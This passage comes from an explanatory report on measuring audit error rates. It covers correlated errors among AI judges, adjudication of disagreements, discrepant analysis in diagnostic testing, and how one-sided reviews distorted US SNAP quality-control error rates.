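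The drawback is that nobody rechecks a case when both reviewers make the same mistake. Lyberg cites a series of tests from 1977 in which an expert examined occupation codes that coders had agreed on and judged 0.7% to 1.8% of them wrong. These figures are uncertain because they rely on one expert's judgment. They are low for the time, when an error rate of 10% was not unusual for occupation codes. But in an audit of a system that rarely errs, mistakes at that rate could produce nearly as many false findings as real ones.

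A majority can also outvote a better coder. In an example from cause-of-death coding, the instructions assign code 111 to a certain diagnosis, but a later instruction changes the code to 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who stop reading after the first instruction will outvote a colleague who read both, and the office will record an error against the careful coder. US health officials tested whether poor coders generally harmed good coders' results in this way and concluded that they did not. Lyberg accepts this but argues that good coders must occasionally be outvoted, especially when an office issues new instructions during a census and some coders are slow to learn them. An organisation that changes its content rules every few weeks could easily have the same problem.

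### Several AI auditors

AI auditors make it easy to collect many votes on each case, but their mistakes tend to coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies.

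An AI auditor can share errors both with other auditors and with the AI system it audits. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

Researchers often express the loss of independence as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = number of auditors ÷ (1 + (number of auditors − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

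Nine auditors count as nine votes if there is no correlation between them, and as one vote if the correlation is perfect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would count as only about 2.6.

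The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although an organisation would need an answer key to know which member that was. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors may have been reasonable readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and people often disagreed. But the models were worth only 2.0 votes on a separate test with less disputed answers. By the same measure, ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks, but this comparison favours people because people also supplied the right answers.

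Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two auditors each err on 8% of cases, both will err on 0.64% of cases if their errors are independent, but on about 4.8% if the correlation is 0.56. With that correlation, the second auditor would miss nearly 60% of the first auditor's errors.

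Choosing auditors from different companies doesn't solve the problem. In Kohli's panel, the three most closely correlated pairs each combined auditors from different companies. Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing strong and weak models. Their six leading models were worth 1.9 independent votes, and adding five small open models raised that to 3.8. But the extra independence did not always make the verdicts more accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3% against 68.0%.

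A different kind of model may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, language models that reason before answering gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected the two kinds of model to make different mistakes. Human raters supplied the reference answers, so some of the shared errors may be the raters' mistakes.

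Running one model twice shows even less. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested AI judges on pairs of answers. The verdicts of two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly changed between runs but depended heavily on which answer came first, so repeating the test would have made both look reliable.

A person may be a more useful second auditor for an AI than another AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models assessing cancer research papers tended to name the same limitations as one another, while human experts named different ones that complemented each other. The study tested written criticism, not audit labels, so this evidence is only suggestive.

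An organisation should not treat each AI auditor's vote as a separate observation, however it chooses the auditors. Ten models that label the same 1,000 decisions provide evidence about only 1,000 decisions. Hossain and colleagues tested whether one set of answers was better than another. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was statistically significant when they counted each vote separately but not when they counted each case once.

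### Reviewing every case twice or only some

Reviewing every case twice makes sense when the organisation wants to correct individual decisions, because each additional error found helps somebody. If the aim is to learn how good the auditors are, a random sample of cases may be enough, but it has to be large when errors are rare. A random 200 of the 1,000 invented decisions would contain about four wrong ones, and both auditors would find only two or three of them. To estimate the first auditor's detection rate to within about 11 percentage points, the second auditor would need to find about 50 real errors. At a 2% error rate, that means reviewing about 3,100 decisions twice.

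*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) proposes adding a small random sample to voluntary disease testing and drawing it only after the voluntary testing has closed, so that it can't influence who volunteers. The overlap formula is then valid if the test makes no errors. An audit can likewise choose the cases for double review after the first auditor has finished. Otherwise the first auditor might take more or less care over those cases. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that their first readers might have worked differently without a second reader as a safety net.

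Random selection doesn't make two fallible auditors independent, because they can still miss the same hard cases, so the second reviewer has to find practically every error in the random sample. In *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), specialists examined the medical records of 200 randomly chosen breast cancer patients to a standard the paper describes as arguably perfect. Their review also showed how many of the cases flagged by an existing, error-prone source were real, which solved the problem of false alarms. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) extends the design to imperfect tests, but the calculation then needs the tests' sensitivity and specificity.

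A few hundred slow, expert reviews may be more useful than having ordinary auditors review every case again, if the organisation can find suitable experts. Lyberg, however, doubts that anyone codes complex answers without error.

Census offices didn't always choose cases for double review at random. In the 1965 Swedish census, supervisors mostly had all of a coder's work verified while the coder was inexperienced, and only a sample of it later. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it over-represents weaker coders among the double-reviewed cases. An organisation that selects its auditors' work for double review in this way has to weight the results before applying them to the whole audit.

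## Settling disagreements between auditor and system

When a blind auditor and an automated system disagree, either may be wrong. In the invented sample of 1,000 decisions, about 10 of the blind auditor's 26 findings are false alarms, so it seems sensible to get another opinion before counting them. In adjudication, a further reviewer or a panel settles the case. This usually makes individual verdicts more reliable, but it can make the measured error rate less accurate, depending on which cases the organisation sends to adjudication.

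### How adjudication works

Adjudication usually takes four steps:

1. The organisation selects the cases. Most often these are the findings, which in a blind audit are the cases where the auditor's answer differs from the system's.
2. The adjudicator receives the case file, with or without the two answers.
3. The adjudicator decides the case and records a verdict and a reason.
4. The organisation replaces the auditor's label with the adjudicator's verdict and recalculates the error rate.

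*Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* describes this procedure for a program that reads photographs of culture plates to find drug-resistant bacteria. The researchers compared the program's readings with those of laboratory technologists. When the two differed, a supervisor or the laboratory director reviewed the photograph. They attributed every disagreement to one of three causes: residue from the sample had coloured the plate, the colour was a borderline one that the laboratory would not have followed up, or the technologist had missed a colony. Recording the cause is useful because the first is a fault in the program, the second is a question of which colours should count as positive, and the third is an auditor's mistake.

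The adjudicator can be a third reviewer or a panel, as in English breast screening, or an expert, as at Statistics Sweden. An expert isn't necessarily independent, though. If the expert wrote the guidance that both the auditors and the system follow, they may share the misreading that caused an error, and would then overrule an auditor who had noticed it.

Asking the system or the original auditor to try again cannot replace adjudication. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that repeating either of two conflicting tests gives no useful information about their accuracy.

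### What the adjudicator should see

An adjudicator who knows which answer came from the system may defer to the machine or side with a colleague. The organisation can prevent this by presenting the answers without their sources and in random order, as in the parsing experiment where a fifth student compared competing analyses. It may also have to remove the reasons given for each answer, since their writing style can reveal which answer is the machine's.

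Even unlabelled answers influence the adjudicator. They direct attention to the disputed point, which saves time, but they also suggest that one of the two must be right. An adjudicator who sees neither answer can reach a third one, but may overlook a document that the auditor had found. The adjudicator could record a decision before looking at the two unlabelled answers, as in sequential unmasking.

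### When both answers are acceptable

If the form only lets the adjudicator choose a winner, some acceptable decisions will be counted as errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 coded answers, the auditor disagreed with the system on 20 real errors and on about 50 answers for which either of two codes was acceptable. An adjudicator who had to pick one code for each of the 50, and picked at random, would side with the auditor on about 25. The measured error rate would be about 4.5%. If the adjudicator could record that both codes were acceptable, the measured rate would be 2%.

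| Adjudicator's verdict | How to count the system's decision |
|---|---|
| The system is right | Correct |
| The auditor is right | Wrong |
| Both answers are acceptable | Correct, if the audit asks whether decisions were defensible |
| Neither answer is acceptable | Wrong, even though the auditor was wrong as well |
| The evidence does not settle the case | Correct in one calculation and wrong in another |

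*Moderate positive predictive value of a multiplex real-time PCR on whole blood* shows how to handle the last row. An expert panel reviewed disputed results from a blood test for bacteria in critically ill patients and classed some as "undetermined". The researchers counted these first as false positives and then as true positives, and reported the results as a range. If an adjudicator upheld 14 of the blind auditor's 26 findings and could not settle another 4, the organisation could likewise report a range of 1.4% to 1.8%, because dropping the unsettled cases would hide the uncertainty.

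### Discussion or separate votes

Panel members can discuss a case until they agree, or they can vote separately. Separate voting stops one member's mistake from spreading to the others. If three adjudicators are each right on 90% of disputed cases and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right on about 97%. A split vote also shows that a case was difficult, which is lost in a consensus verdict.

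But voters can't learn from each other. In the cause-of-death example, a discussion would have let the careful coder show the other two the instruction they had missed. However, a junior panel member might defer to a senior one in a discussion, as second examiners seemed to do in the firearms study.

This evidence is indirect, because neither example involved an adjudication panel. A reasonable compromise is to have members vote separately, discuss only the cases they split on, and vote again. The organisation should keep both sets of votes. If members nearly always move towards the same person's view, they may be deferring to that person rather than being persuaded.

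### Why checking only findings lowers the measured rate

Suppose the organisation sends all 26 findings from the blind auditor to an adjudicator who never makes a mistake. The adjudicator upholds the 16 real errors and overturns the 10 false alarms. Nobody re-examines the other 974 decisions, so the four errors the auditor missed still count as correct. The measured error rate falls from 2.6% to 1.6%, below the true 2%. If the audit uses open review instead, the same adjudicator upholds 10 of 12 findings, and the measured rate is 1.0%, half the true rate.

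This is one-sided adjudication, in which only findings get a second look. With a perfect adjudicator, the false-alarm term drops out of the measured-rate equation:

measured error rate after one-sided adjudication = detection rate × true error rate

The result is too low unless the auditor catches every error. Whether it is closer to the truth than the original figure depends on how many errors the auditor misses and how many false alarms the auditor raises.

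| True error rate | Blind, before adjudication | Blind, after | Open, before adjudication | Open, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 8.0% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

One-sided adjudication by a perfect adjudicator improves the estimate only if the auditor makes more than twice as many false alarms as misses. This blind auditor does so only when the true error rate is below about 2.4%, and the open auditor only when it is below about 0.2%, so adjudication would make most open audits less accurate.

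An imperfect adjudicator also overturns some real errors. One-sided adjudication can remove findings but never add any, so even a careless adjudicator lowers the measured error rate. Deciding each of the 26 findings by coin toss would leave about 13, for a reported error rate of 1.3%. This gives anyone who benefits from a low rate an incentive to use one-sided adjudication. Selective second reviews also distorted US audits of food assistance.

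The adjudicated rate can also fall when the system has not improved. If the blind auditor tires and catches 60% of errors instead of 80%, the rate drops from 1.6% to 1.2%. The adjudicator would not notice, because the extra missed errors never reach them.

Double review reduces the problem. If two independent blind auditors label every case and a perfect adjudicator settles the roughly 26 cases on which they differ, the measured rate is about 1.9%. The adjudicator sees most of the errors that one auditor misses, because the other auditor flags them. But errors that both auditors miss are still counted as correct.

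### Discrepant analysis in laboratory medicine

Medical researchers argued over the same fault in the 1990s. To evaluate a new diagnostic test, a laboratory often compares it with an older test that also makes mistakes. In discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution, the laboratory runs a third test on the samples where the first two disagree. It then uses the third test to correct the older test's results before calculating the new test's accuracy. The new test corresponds to the automated system, the older test to the auditor, and the third test to the adjudicator.

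Researchers commonly used this method to evaluate new DNA-based tests for chlamydia. In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (*The Lancet*, 1996), Hadgu argued that it overstates both sensitivity and specificity, even when the third test is perfect, and concluded that researchers should not use it to evaluate diagnostic tests.

The FDA guidance gives an invented example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The table rearranges the example's figures to show where the new test is right and wrong.

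| New test | Older test | People | New test right | New test wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 165 | 6 |
| Total | | 220 | 212 | 8 |

The two tests disagree on 9 people, so treating each disagreement as an error by the new test gives an error rate of 4.1%. A perfect third test shows that the new test was right about 8 of the 9. If the laboratory then assumes that both tests are right whenever they agree, the new test appears to have made only one error, a rate of 0.5%. Its true error rate is 3.6%, because both tests were wrong about another 7 people, so the estimate was much more accurate before the disagreements were resolved.

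The older test would be a very poor auditor of the new one, because it disagrees with only one of the new test's 8 errors, a detection rate of 12.5%. The revised table also overstates the new test's sensitivity as 98% (45 of 46), when the test actually detects 44 of the 51 people with the condition, or 86%.

The FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect comparison test. It advises laboratories to report the original table, and to report any third test's results separately. It also points out that settling the disagreements by tossing a coin would improve the apparent agreement.

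### The defence of discrepant analysis

Researchers had good reason to want to correct the results of cell culture, the usual comparison test for chlamydia. Culture missed many infections, so a new test that detected them would appear to produce false positives. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* therefore compared the bias from discrepant analysis with the bias from relying on culture alone. It found that discrepant analysis biased specificity only slightly, and usually less than culture did, but that its sensitivity estimates were less reliable.

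An invented example shows why. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are infected. Culture detects 70% of infections and never gives a false positive. The new test detects 90% and gives false positives for 1% of uninfected people, and the two tests miss infections independently. The laboratory uses a perfect third test on samples that are positive on the new test but negative on culture.

| | Compared with culture | After discrepant analysis | Truth |
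|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the new test | 96.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity of the new test | 90.0% | 92.8% | 90.0% |

Discrepant analysis corrects specificity almost perfectly because the 3 infections that both tests missed are very few compared with about 900 uninfected people. They are a larger share of the 100 infected people, so sensitivity is overestimated. If the tests tended to miss the same people, and both missed 8 infections instead of 3, the resolved sensitivity would be 97.8%.

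Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias usually makes the new test look better than it is, and that its size depends predictably on the accuracy of the tests. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, showed that the resolved estimates are always higher than the unresolved ones but not always further from the truth. The defenders were therefore right that resolving disagreements can help. But a laboratory that has examined only the disagreements can't tell whether resolving them helped, because that depends on the errors the tests share.

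### How recent test evaluations report disagreements

Some recent evaluations follow the FDA's advice. Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues (2023), in *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, compared a rapid genetic test for joint infections with standard laboratory methods on 1,544 samples. They reported a sensitivity of 90.5% and a specificity of 99.6% for detecting microorganisms, without changing any results. They separately reported further tests of the disagreements, which supported the new test in 76 of 79 apparent false positives but only 2 of 20 apparent misses. Readers can see that the new test probably found infections that culture had missed, and that nobody retested the samples on which the methods agreed. *Multicenter Evaluation of the BIOFIRE Blood Culture Identification 2 Panel* reports its results in the same way.

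In other evaluations, a third test can still change the figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the Idylla IDH1-2 Mutation Assay Kit*, a 2026 study of a test for brain tumour mutations, included third-method results for disputed samples in its final analysis where these were available.

*Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (Pryce, Haygarth and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests for respiratory viruses, RespiV and BioFire, before and after settling their disagreements. The researchers ran both tests on 2,000 swabs. For the virus that causes Covid-19, the tests agreed on 98.6% of swabs and disagreed on 29. The researchers ran a third test on those 29 and took the majority result of the three tests as the reference. RespiV then agreed with the reference on 99.4% of swabs and BioFire on 99.2%.

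Both tests seemed to improve because the third test split the 29 disagreements between them, with 13 counted against RespiV and 16 against BioFire. The 1,971 swabs on which the two tests agreed never had a third test, so the rise in agreement is not evidence that either test is more accurate than the first comparison suggested. The third test does help to explain the disagreements, and the researchers regard it as a strength of the study.

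The influenza results show that an adjudicator can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to skill. RespiV detected influenza A in 14 swabs that the majority result classed as negative. Sequencing found influenza A in the genetic material that RespiV had copied from all 14. Pryce and colleagues couldn't rule out contamination, but they thought it more likely that the swabs had contained very little virus, which had degraded in storage before the third test. An adjudicator who receives an incomplete or altered benefit file could make a similar mistake, so the organisation should preserve the evidence as it stood when the system made its decision.

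Chlamydia researchers later adopted a rule that excludes the new test's result when deciding who is infected. *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) describes its simplest form, in which a person counts as infected if at least two of four comparison tests are positive. An audit could similarly have a fixed panel label every case, whatever the system had decided. The panel would examine both agreed and disputed cases. It could still be wrong, though, and the chlamydia rule introduces a bias, which is the subject of the 2012 paper.

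### Checking only what the system flagged

An organisation can make a similar mistake earlier in the audit, when it chooses which of the system's decisions to examine. If the system searches for something, such as fraud or banned content, an easy check is to read the items it flagged and calculate its precision, the share of those items that it was right to flag. But this check doesn't cover the items the system missed.

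*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to check only the cases a system flags. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Some postings it labelled remote appeared to be false positives when compared with a field that employers had filled in, but 86% of these were remote according to their own text. A check of the flagged postings would therefore have shown that the model was highly precise, but not that it missed 55% of the remote jobs.

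The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work near the top, and to miss long ones that mentioned it once further down. The longer postings were usually for better-paid jobs. Among otherwise similar postings, the remote jobs that the model missed paid about 8% more than those it caught. Mostly because of these misses, an analysis based on the model's labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Labelling more postings with the same model would not have corrected this.

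Farahat instead drew postings from both the flagged and the unflagged group. Two readers, one of which could be a language model, judged them by a written rule without seeing the salary. When a person could see the salary, their judgments of whether a job was remote followed pay about three times as steeply as when it was hidden. The evidence for that difference is only suggestive, but it is a reason to hide such information from adjudicators too.

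Finding misses takes a lot of reading because they are scattered through the larger group of unflagged postings. In the part of the data where remote work was rarest, 44 of the 3,536 unflagged postings were remote according to the employers' field, or about one in 80. An auditor would have to read all 26 flagged postings to check the model's precision there, but hundreds of unflagged ones for a reasonable estimate of how many it had missed.

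### Sending agreed cases to the adjudicator

The remedy for one-sided adjudication is to send the adjudicator who reviews the findings a random share of the agreed cases too, which in an audit are the decisions the auditor labelled "correct". FDA says the result is unbiased only if the third test is the best available standard and covers at least a sample of the cases on which the first two tests agreed.

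Hawkins and colleagues worked out the calculation and illustrated it with 3,000 invented specimens. A new test and an older one agreed on 2,200 of these and disagreed on 800. If a laboratory used a perfect third test on only the 800 disagreements, it would conclude that the new test was wrong on 13% of specimens. Hawkins and colleagues instead applied the third test to 200 specimens chosen at random from each of the four combinations of results. Their figures, weighted by the size of each group, imply that the new test was wrong on 18%. Both designs need 800 third tests, but only the random selection from all four groups includes errors that the two tests share. An ordinary random sample would have needed about 1,450 third tests to estimate the new test's sensitivity as precisely.

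As with double review, the organisation should draw the agreed cases only after the auditor has finished. It should then mix them with the findings and remove anything that shows which group a case came from. The adjudicator could still tell the groups apart if each finding came with two competing answers and each agreed case with only one, so the adjudicator has to decide all the cases without seeing any answers, at least at first. The organisation should also include enough agreed cases. If there are too few, the adjudicator can guess that any given case was disputed, as in the Social Security Administration's study.

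When errors are rare, a small sample of agreed cases gives a very uncertain estimate. Suppose four of the 974 decisions that the blind auditor labelled "correct" are wrong, and the adjudicator checks 200 of the 974. There is about a 40% chance that the 200 include none of the four, which leaves the estimate at 1.6%. If the adjudicator finds one, it represents about five errors among all 974 decisions, and the estimate rises to 2.1%. If the adjudicator finds two, it rises to 2.6%. Over many such samples the estimates would average the true 2%, but the estimate from a single audit could be far from it.

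The organisation can reduce the uncertainty by checking more cases where the auditor and the system agreed, or by sampling more heavily where it expects missed errors, such as among cases the auditor was unsure about. If it samples unevenly, it has to weight the results to correct for this. It should still draw some cases from every group, since a confident auditor may have misread a rule.

The adjudicator also has to be much more accurate than the auditor. If the adjudicator wrongly rejects 1% of correct decisions, the 200 agreed cases will produce about two false errors. Once scaled up, these add about one percentage point to the estimated error rate, which is half the true rate. Having someone else confirm only the errors that the adjudicator finds would repeat the one-sided procedure, this time on the adjudicator's decisions. A panel that examines all 226 cases would avoid this.

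*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, found that researchers still need to establish whether checking some agreed cases removes enough of the bias. The calculation is sound when the sample is random and the adjudicator is perfect. The versions in the review used a third test that could also be wrong, which is more realistic for an audit.

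### When checking only findings is enough

One-sided adjudication makes sense when the aim is to correct individual decisions. The organisation should check the 26 decisions that the blind auditor labelled "wrong" before reversing them, because about 10 are correct. Checking the other 974 would find only four more errors, so the adjudicator's time is probably better spent on findings from a new sample, unless those four errors could do serious harm.

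Checking only the disagreements can also be enough to compare two systems that make yes/no decisions on the same cases. When both systems give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so these cases don't affect the difference between their error rates. In the FDA's example, the third test agreed with the new test 8 times and with the older one once, which implies that the new test made 7 fewer errors. The full figures confirm this, as the new test made 8 errors and the older one made 15. But the disagreements would have been the same if the totals had been 1 and 8, so an organisation can use this method to choose the better system but not to measure its error rate.

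An organisation that has adjudicated only the auditor's findings can still publish the result as a minimum. If the adjudicator is reliable, 16 upheld findings mean that at least 1.6% of the sampled decisions were wrong. The organisation should also report the original 2.6% and the number of decisions that nobody re-examined.

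## Selective second looks in US food assistance audits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, is a well-documented case of selective second looks distorting an official error rate. State caseworkers use computer systems to decide which low-income households qualify for help with groceries and how much they receive. Although these decisions aren't automated, the same audit design could fail in the same way if software made them.

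### How the official rate is calculated

Each month, a state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. Its quality control reviewers interview each household and check its income and expenses. They know what the caseworker awarded, so the review is open, but they must calculate from scratch what the household should have received.

The Food and Nutrition Service is the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) agency that oversees SNAP. According to its public guide, *SNAP Quality Control*, states review about 50,000 cases a year, and the agency then re-reviews "approximately half" of them. Other estimates are lower. For example, Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) put the share at about a third in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*.

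The error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid, so it measures dollars rather than decisions. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that pays out $10 million, including $200,000 to ineligible households and $300,000 in overpayments to eligible ones. If the state also underpays others by $100,000, its error rate is 6%. For eligible households, differences of $58 or less don't count in fiscal year 2026. The rate also excludes households wrongly refused benefits, though states review a separate sample of refusals.

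To calculate the official rate, USDA starts with the average error that federal reviewers found in the cases they re-examined. It then adjusts this average according to whether the state had found more or less error in those cases than in its full sample. The formula is in the federal regulations (eCFR). The official rate rises above the state's own figure if federal reviewers find larger errors than the state did in the same cases, and barely differs from it if they accept nearly all of the state's findings.

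### How states reduced their findings

In September 2015, the USDA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published an audit (27601-0002-41) of the error rates for fiscal years 2011 and 2012. In all eight states it covered, consultants or error review committees had worked to reduce the errors that state reviewers found.

An error review committee is supposed to study completed reviews and suggest how to prevent similar errors. In seven of the eight states, a committee or a similar process instead re-examined individual findings before the state reported them. One state sent 53 findings to its committee and reduced or removed the error in 16, which lowered its error rate from 3.45% to 2.91%. Another sent 40 and changed 10, and its rate went from 2.23% to 1.89%. Both rates fell by about 15%. The adjudication was one-sided because cases without a finding did not get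 the same scrutiny.

Private consultants encouraged the practice. One advised states to commend reviewers for every case they confirmed as correct, and taught reviewers not to accept an error until they had explored every way of removing it, although federal policy prohibited such searches. One way was to ask for more payslips than usual, hoping that a longer period would bring the household's average income closer to the caseworker's figure. One reviewer cut an error from $91 to $74 this way. Another found that a household earned more than it had reported, then helped the recipient identify prescription costs that would offset the extra income.

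The prescription costs may have been real. The bias came from looking for unreported expenses only after finding an overpayment, while nobody looked equally hard for mistakes in cases that seemed correct. Because errors below a minimum amount aren't counted, even a small reduction can take an error out of the rate. Under the 2026 threshold, lowering an eligible household's error from $70 to $55 does this.

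In the seven states that hired consultants, the error rate fell by an average of 55% from the year before the hiring to the year after. The Inspector General attributed the drop mainly to the consultants, but the Food and Nutrition Service objected that the audit had not documented other possible causes. The objection has some merit, because a state is more likely to hire help after an unusually bad year, and its rate might have fallen even without the consultants.

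The case records are better evidence, but they show smaller effects. In one state, searches for offsetting information lowered the rate from 3.86% to 3.45%, a fall of about 11%. However, only two states provided notes on these methods, and the notes did not always record everything reviewers had done.

### A one-sided step in the official procedure

The federal handbook also required a second look at only some cases. A reviewer first calculated the correct benefit from the household's circumstances in the sampled month. If the result was close enough to the amount paid, the review ended. Otherwise, the reviewer recalculated the benefit, leaving out changes the household had not been required to report. The reviewer then counted the smaller of the two differences from the amount paid, so the second calculation could reduce or remove a finding but not create one.

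In fiscal year 2012, reviewers ended 12,146 of 56,747 reviews after the initial calculation because the difference was below the threshold. The Inspector General wanted them to finish the analysis before applying the threshold. The agency refused, arguing that this would penalise states that had paid the correct amount under the law.

Not blaming a caseworker for a change that nobody had to report is reasonable, but the same reasoning supports making both calculations in every case. If a caseworker sets a benefit too high and the household's income later falls, the initial calculation may show almost no difference, and the original mistake goes unnoticed.

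### Why the federal re-review missed the problem

Federal reviewers could have restored the errors that states had removed, but in fiscal year 2011 they disagreed with the state in only 129 of 20,022 cases (0.6%).

The Inspector General's staff randomly selected 60 of the re-reviewed cases from the eight states and examined them again, using the same documents. They concluded that federal reviewers had handled 27 improperly. Some of these had more than one fault:

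- In 17 cases, the reviewers had accepted the state's conclusion without enough evidence to check it.
- In 8 cases, they had left contradictory or questionable information unresolved.
- In 10 cases, they had agreed with a determination that was wrong.

One state recorded a recipient's monthly income as $1,751, but the file it sent to the federal reviewer showed that an uncle gave her another $350 to $500 a month.

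If the ten wrong determinations are typical, federal reviewers accepted an incorrect state result in about 17% of cases and rejected one in at most 0.6%, so they caught only about 4% of the states' mistakes. This estimate is rough because it rests on 60 cases and some of the mistakes may not have changed the payment error.

Federal reviewers depended on partial files that the states chose to send, so errors could stay hidden. Supervisors in three regions also said that deadlines could prevent thorough work. One said her managers expected reviewers to accept the state's result unless the file already proved it wrong. Another said that some reviewers hesitated to question more experienced state colleagues.

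The agency's national office had found in its own checks in fiscal years 2012 and 2013 that between 21% and 60% of re-reviews were inadequate, depending on the region. But it used these checks for training and did not require formal corrective action.

### The single-tier proposal and the missing years

The Inspector General recommended that the agency study the costs and benefits of a single tier, in which only federal reviewers or an independent contractor would examine cases. A National Academy panel had proposed a federal single tier in 1987, because state employees were measuring errors that could cost their own state money.

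The agency agreed to reconsider a single tier but cited a 1989 evaluation by the Urban Institute, a research organisation. The evaluation had found no strong evidence that a single tier would change the error rates, and estimated that it would cost the federal government 16% more for the same sample size. The Inspector General replied that the evaluation predated the use of consultants. A single tier would stop states from editing their findings, but it would not by itself make federal reviewers more thorough. Those reviewers had missed errors visible in the files they did have.

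The USDA Food and Nutrition Service reviewed quality control in all 53 state agencies between April 2015 and September 2016. Its *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023) reports that the Service could validate the data from only 11 of them, so it published no state or national error rates for fiscal years 2015 and 2016. More than half of the state agencies had used error review committees improperly.

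Officials had first planned to assign error rates to the states with biased reviews. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate*, an internal briefing from spring 2016, estimated that the national rate for 2015 could be between 4.0% and 7.0%, compared with the 3.66% published for 2014. The wide range shows how hard it is to recover an error rate after reviewers have altered the findings.

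Between 2017 and 2021, the Department of Justice settled with eight states over allegations that they had violated the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, by biasing their reviews. It also settled with a contractor that had supported quality control in all eight.

### What the agency counts as bias

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service had banned much of this conduct a decade before the Inspector General's audit. *Integrity of Quality Control Review Process* (2005) defined bias as treating sampled cases differently from other cases, or some sampled cases differently from others, whether or not anyone intended to change the result. Its examples included adding documents to a sampled file, pressing a household not to participate in the sampled month, and cutting that month's benefit to cancel an apparent overpayment. It also told committees not to review individual cases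 to reduce errors. But in the ten years before the audit, the agency had fully reviewed quality control in only three of the eight states.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Integrity of the SNAP Quality Control System* (2016) is more specific:

- If a state has a second person check its reviews, that person must examine cases with and without errors, either all of them or a sample.
- Committees may discuss individual cases only after the state has sent the results to the federal agency.
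- States may not rate reviewers on how many errors they find, or reward them for agreeing with caseworkers.
- States must give 30 days' notice before hiring a consultant to train reviewers, and must hand over the contract and everything the consultant produces.

The rule on second checks can correct for one-sided adjudication only if states re-examine enough of the cases that first seemed correct, and the memo sets no minimum.

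In 2023, the agency proposed further changes. Reviewers would no longer report to the same immediate supervisor or director as the staff who decide eligibility. Reviews would focus on the caseworker's decision instead of a random month, which would eliminate the one-sided double calculation. If a state could not verify a case, the full benefit in that case would count as an error. The agency had found that some states improperly marked cases as incomplete to lower their error rates, and under this change doing so would no longer lower them.

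The proposal does not appear to have taken effect. In July 2026, the regulations still contained the text on reviewers' prior knowledge of a case that the proposal would have replaced. The regulations now require states to ensure that quality control contractors follow federal rules, and a 2018 law ended the performance bonuses. But states still conduct the initial reviews, and federal reviewers still check only some of them.

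### Higher stakes from 2027

The bonuses had given states a strong reason to lower their measured error rates. Between 2004 and the audit, the agency awarded more than $220 million in bonuses and imposed nearly $27 million in penalties. One state's SNAP director told the Inspector General that bias was "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money".

Much more money will soon depend on the rate. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but a 2025 law requires states with error rates of 6% or more to pay part of it from October 2027. The table shows how the new scale would apply to the rates for fiscal year 2025, using Bauer and Schanzenbach's counts.

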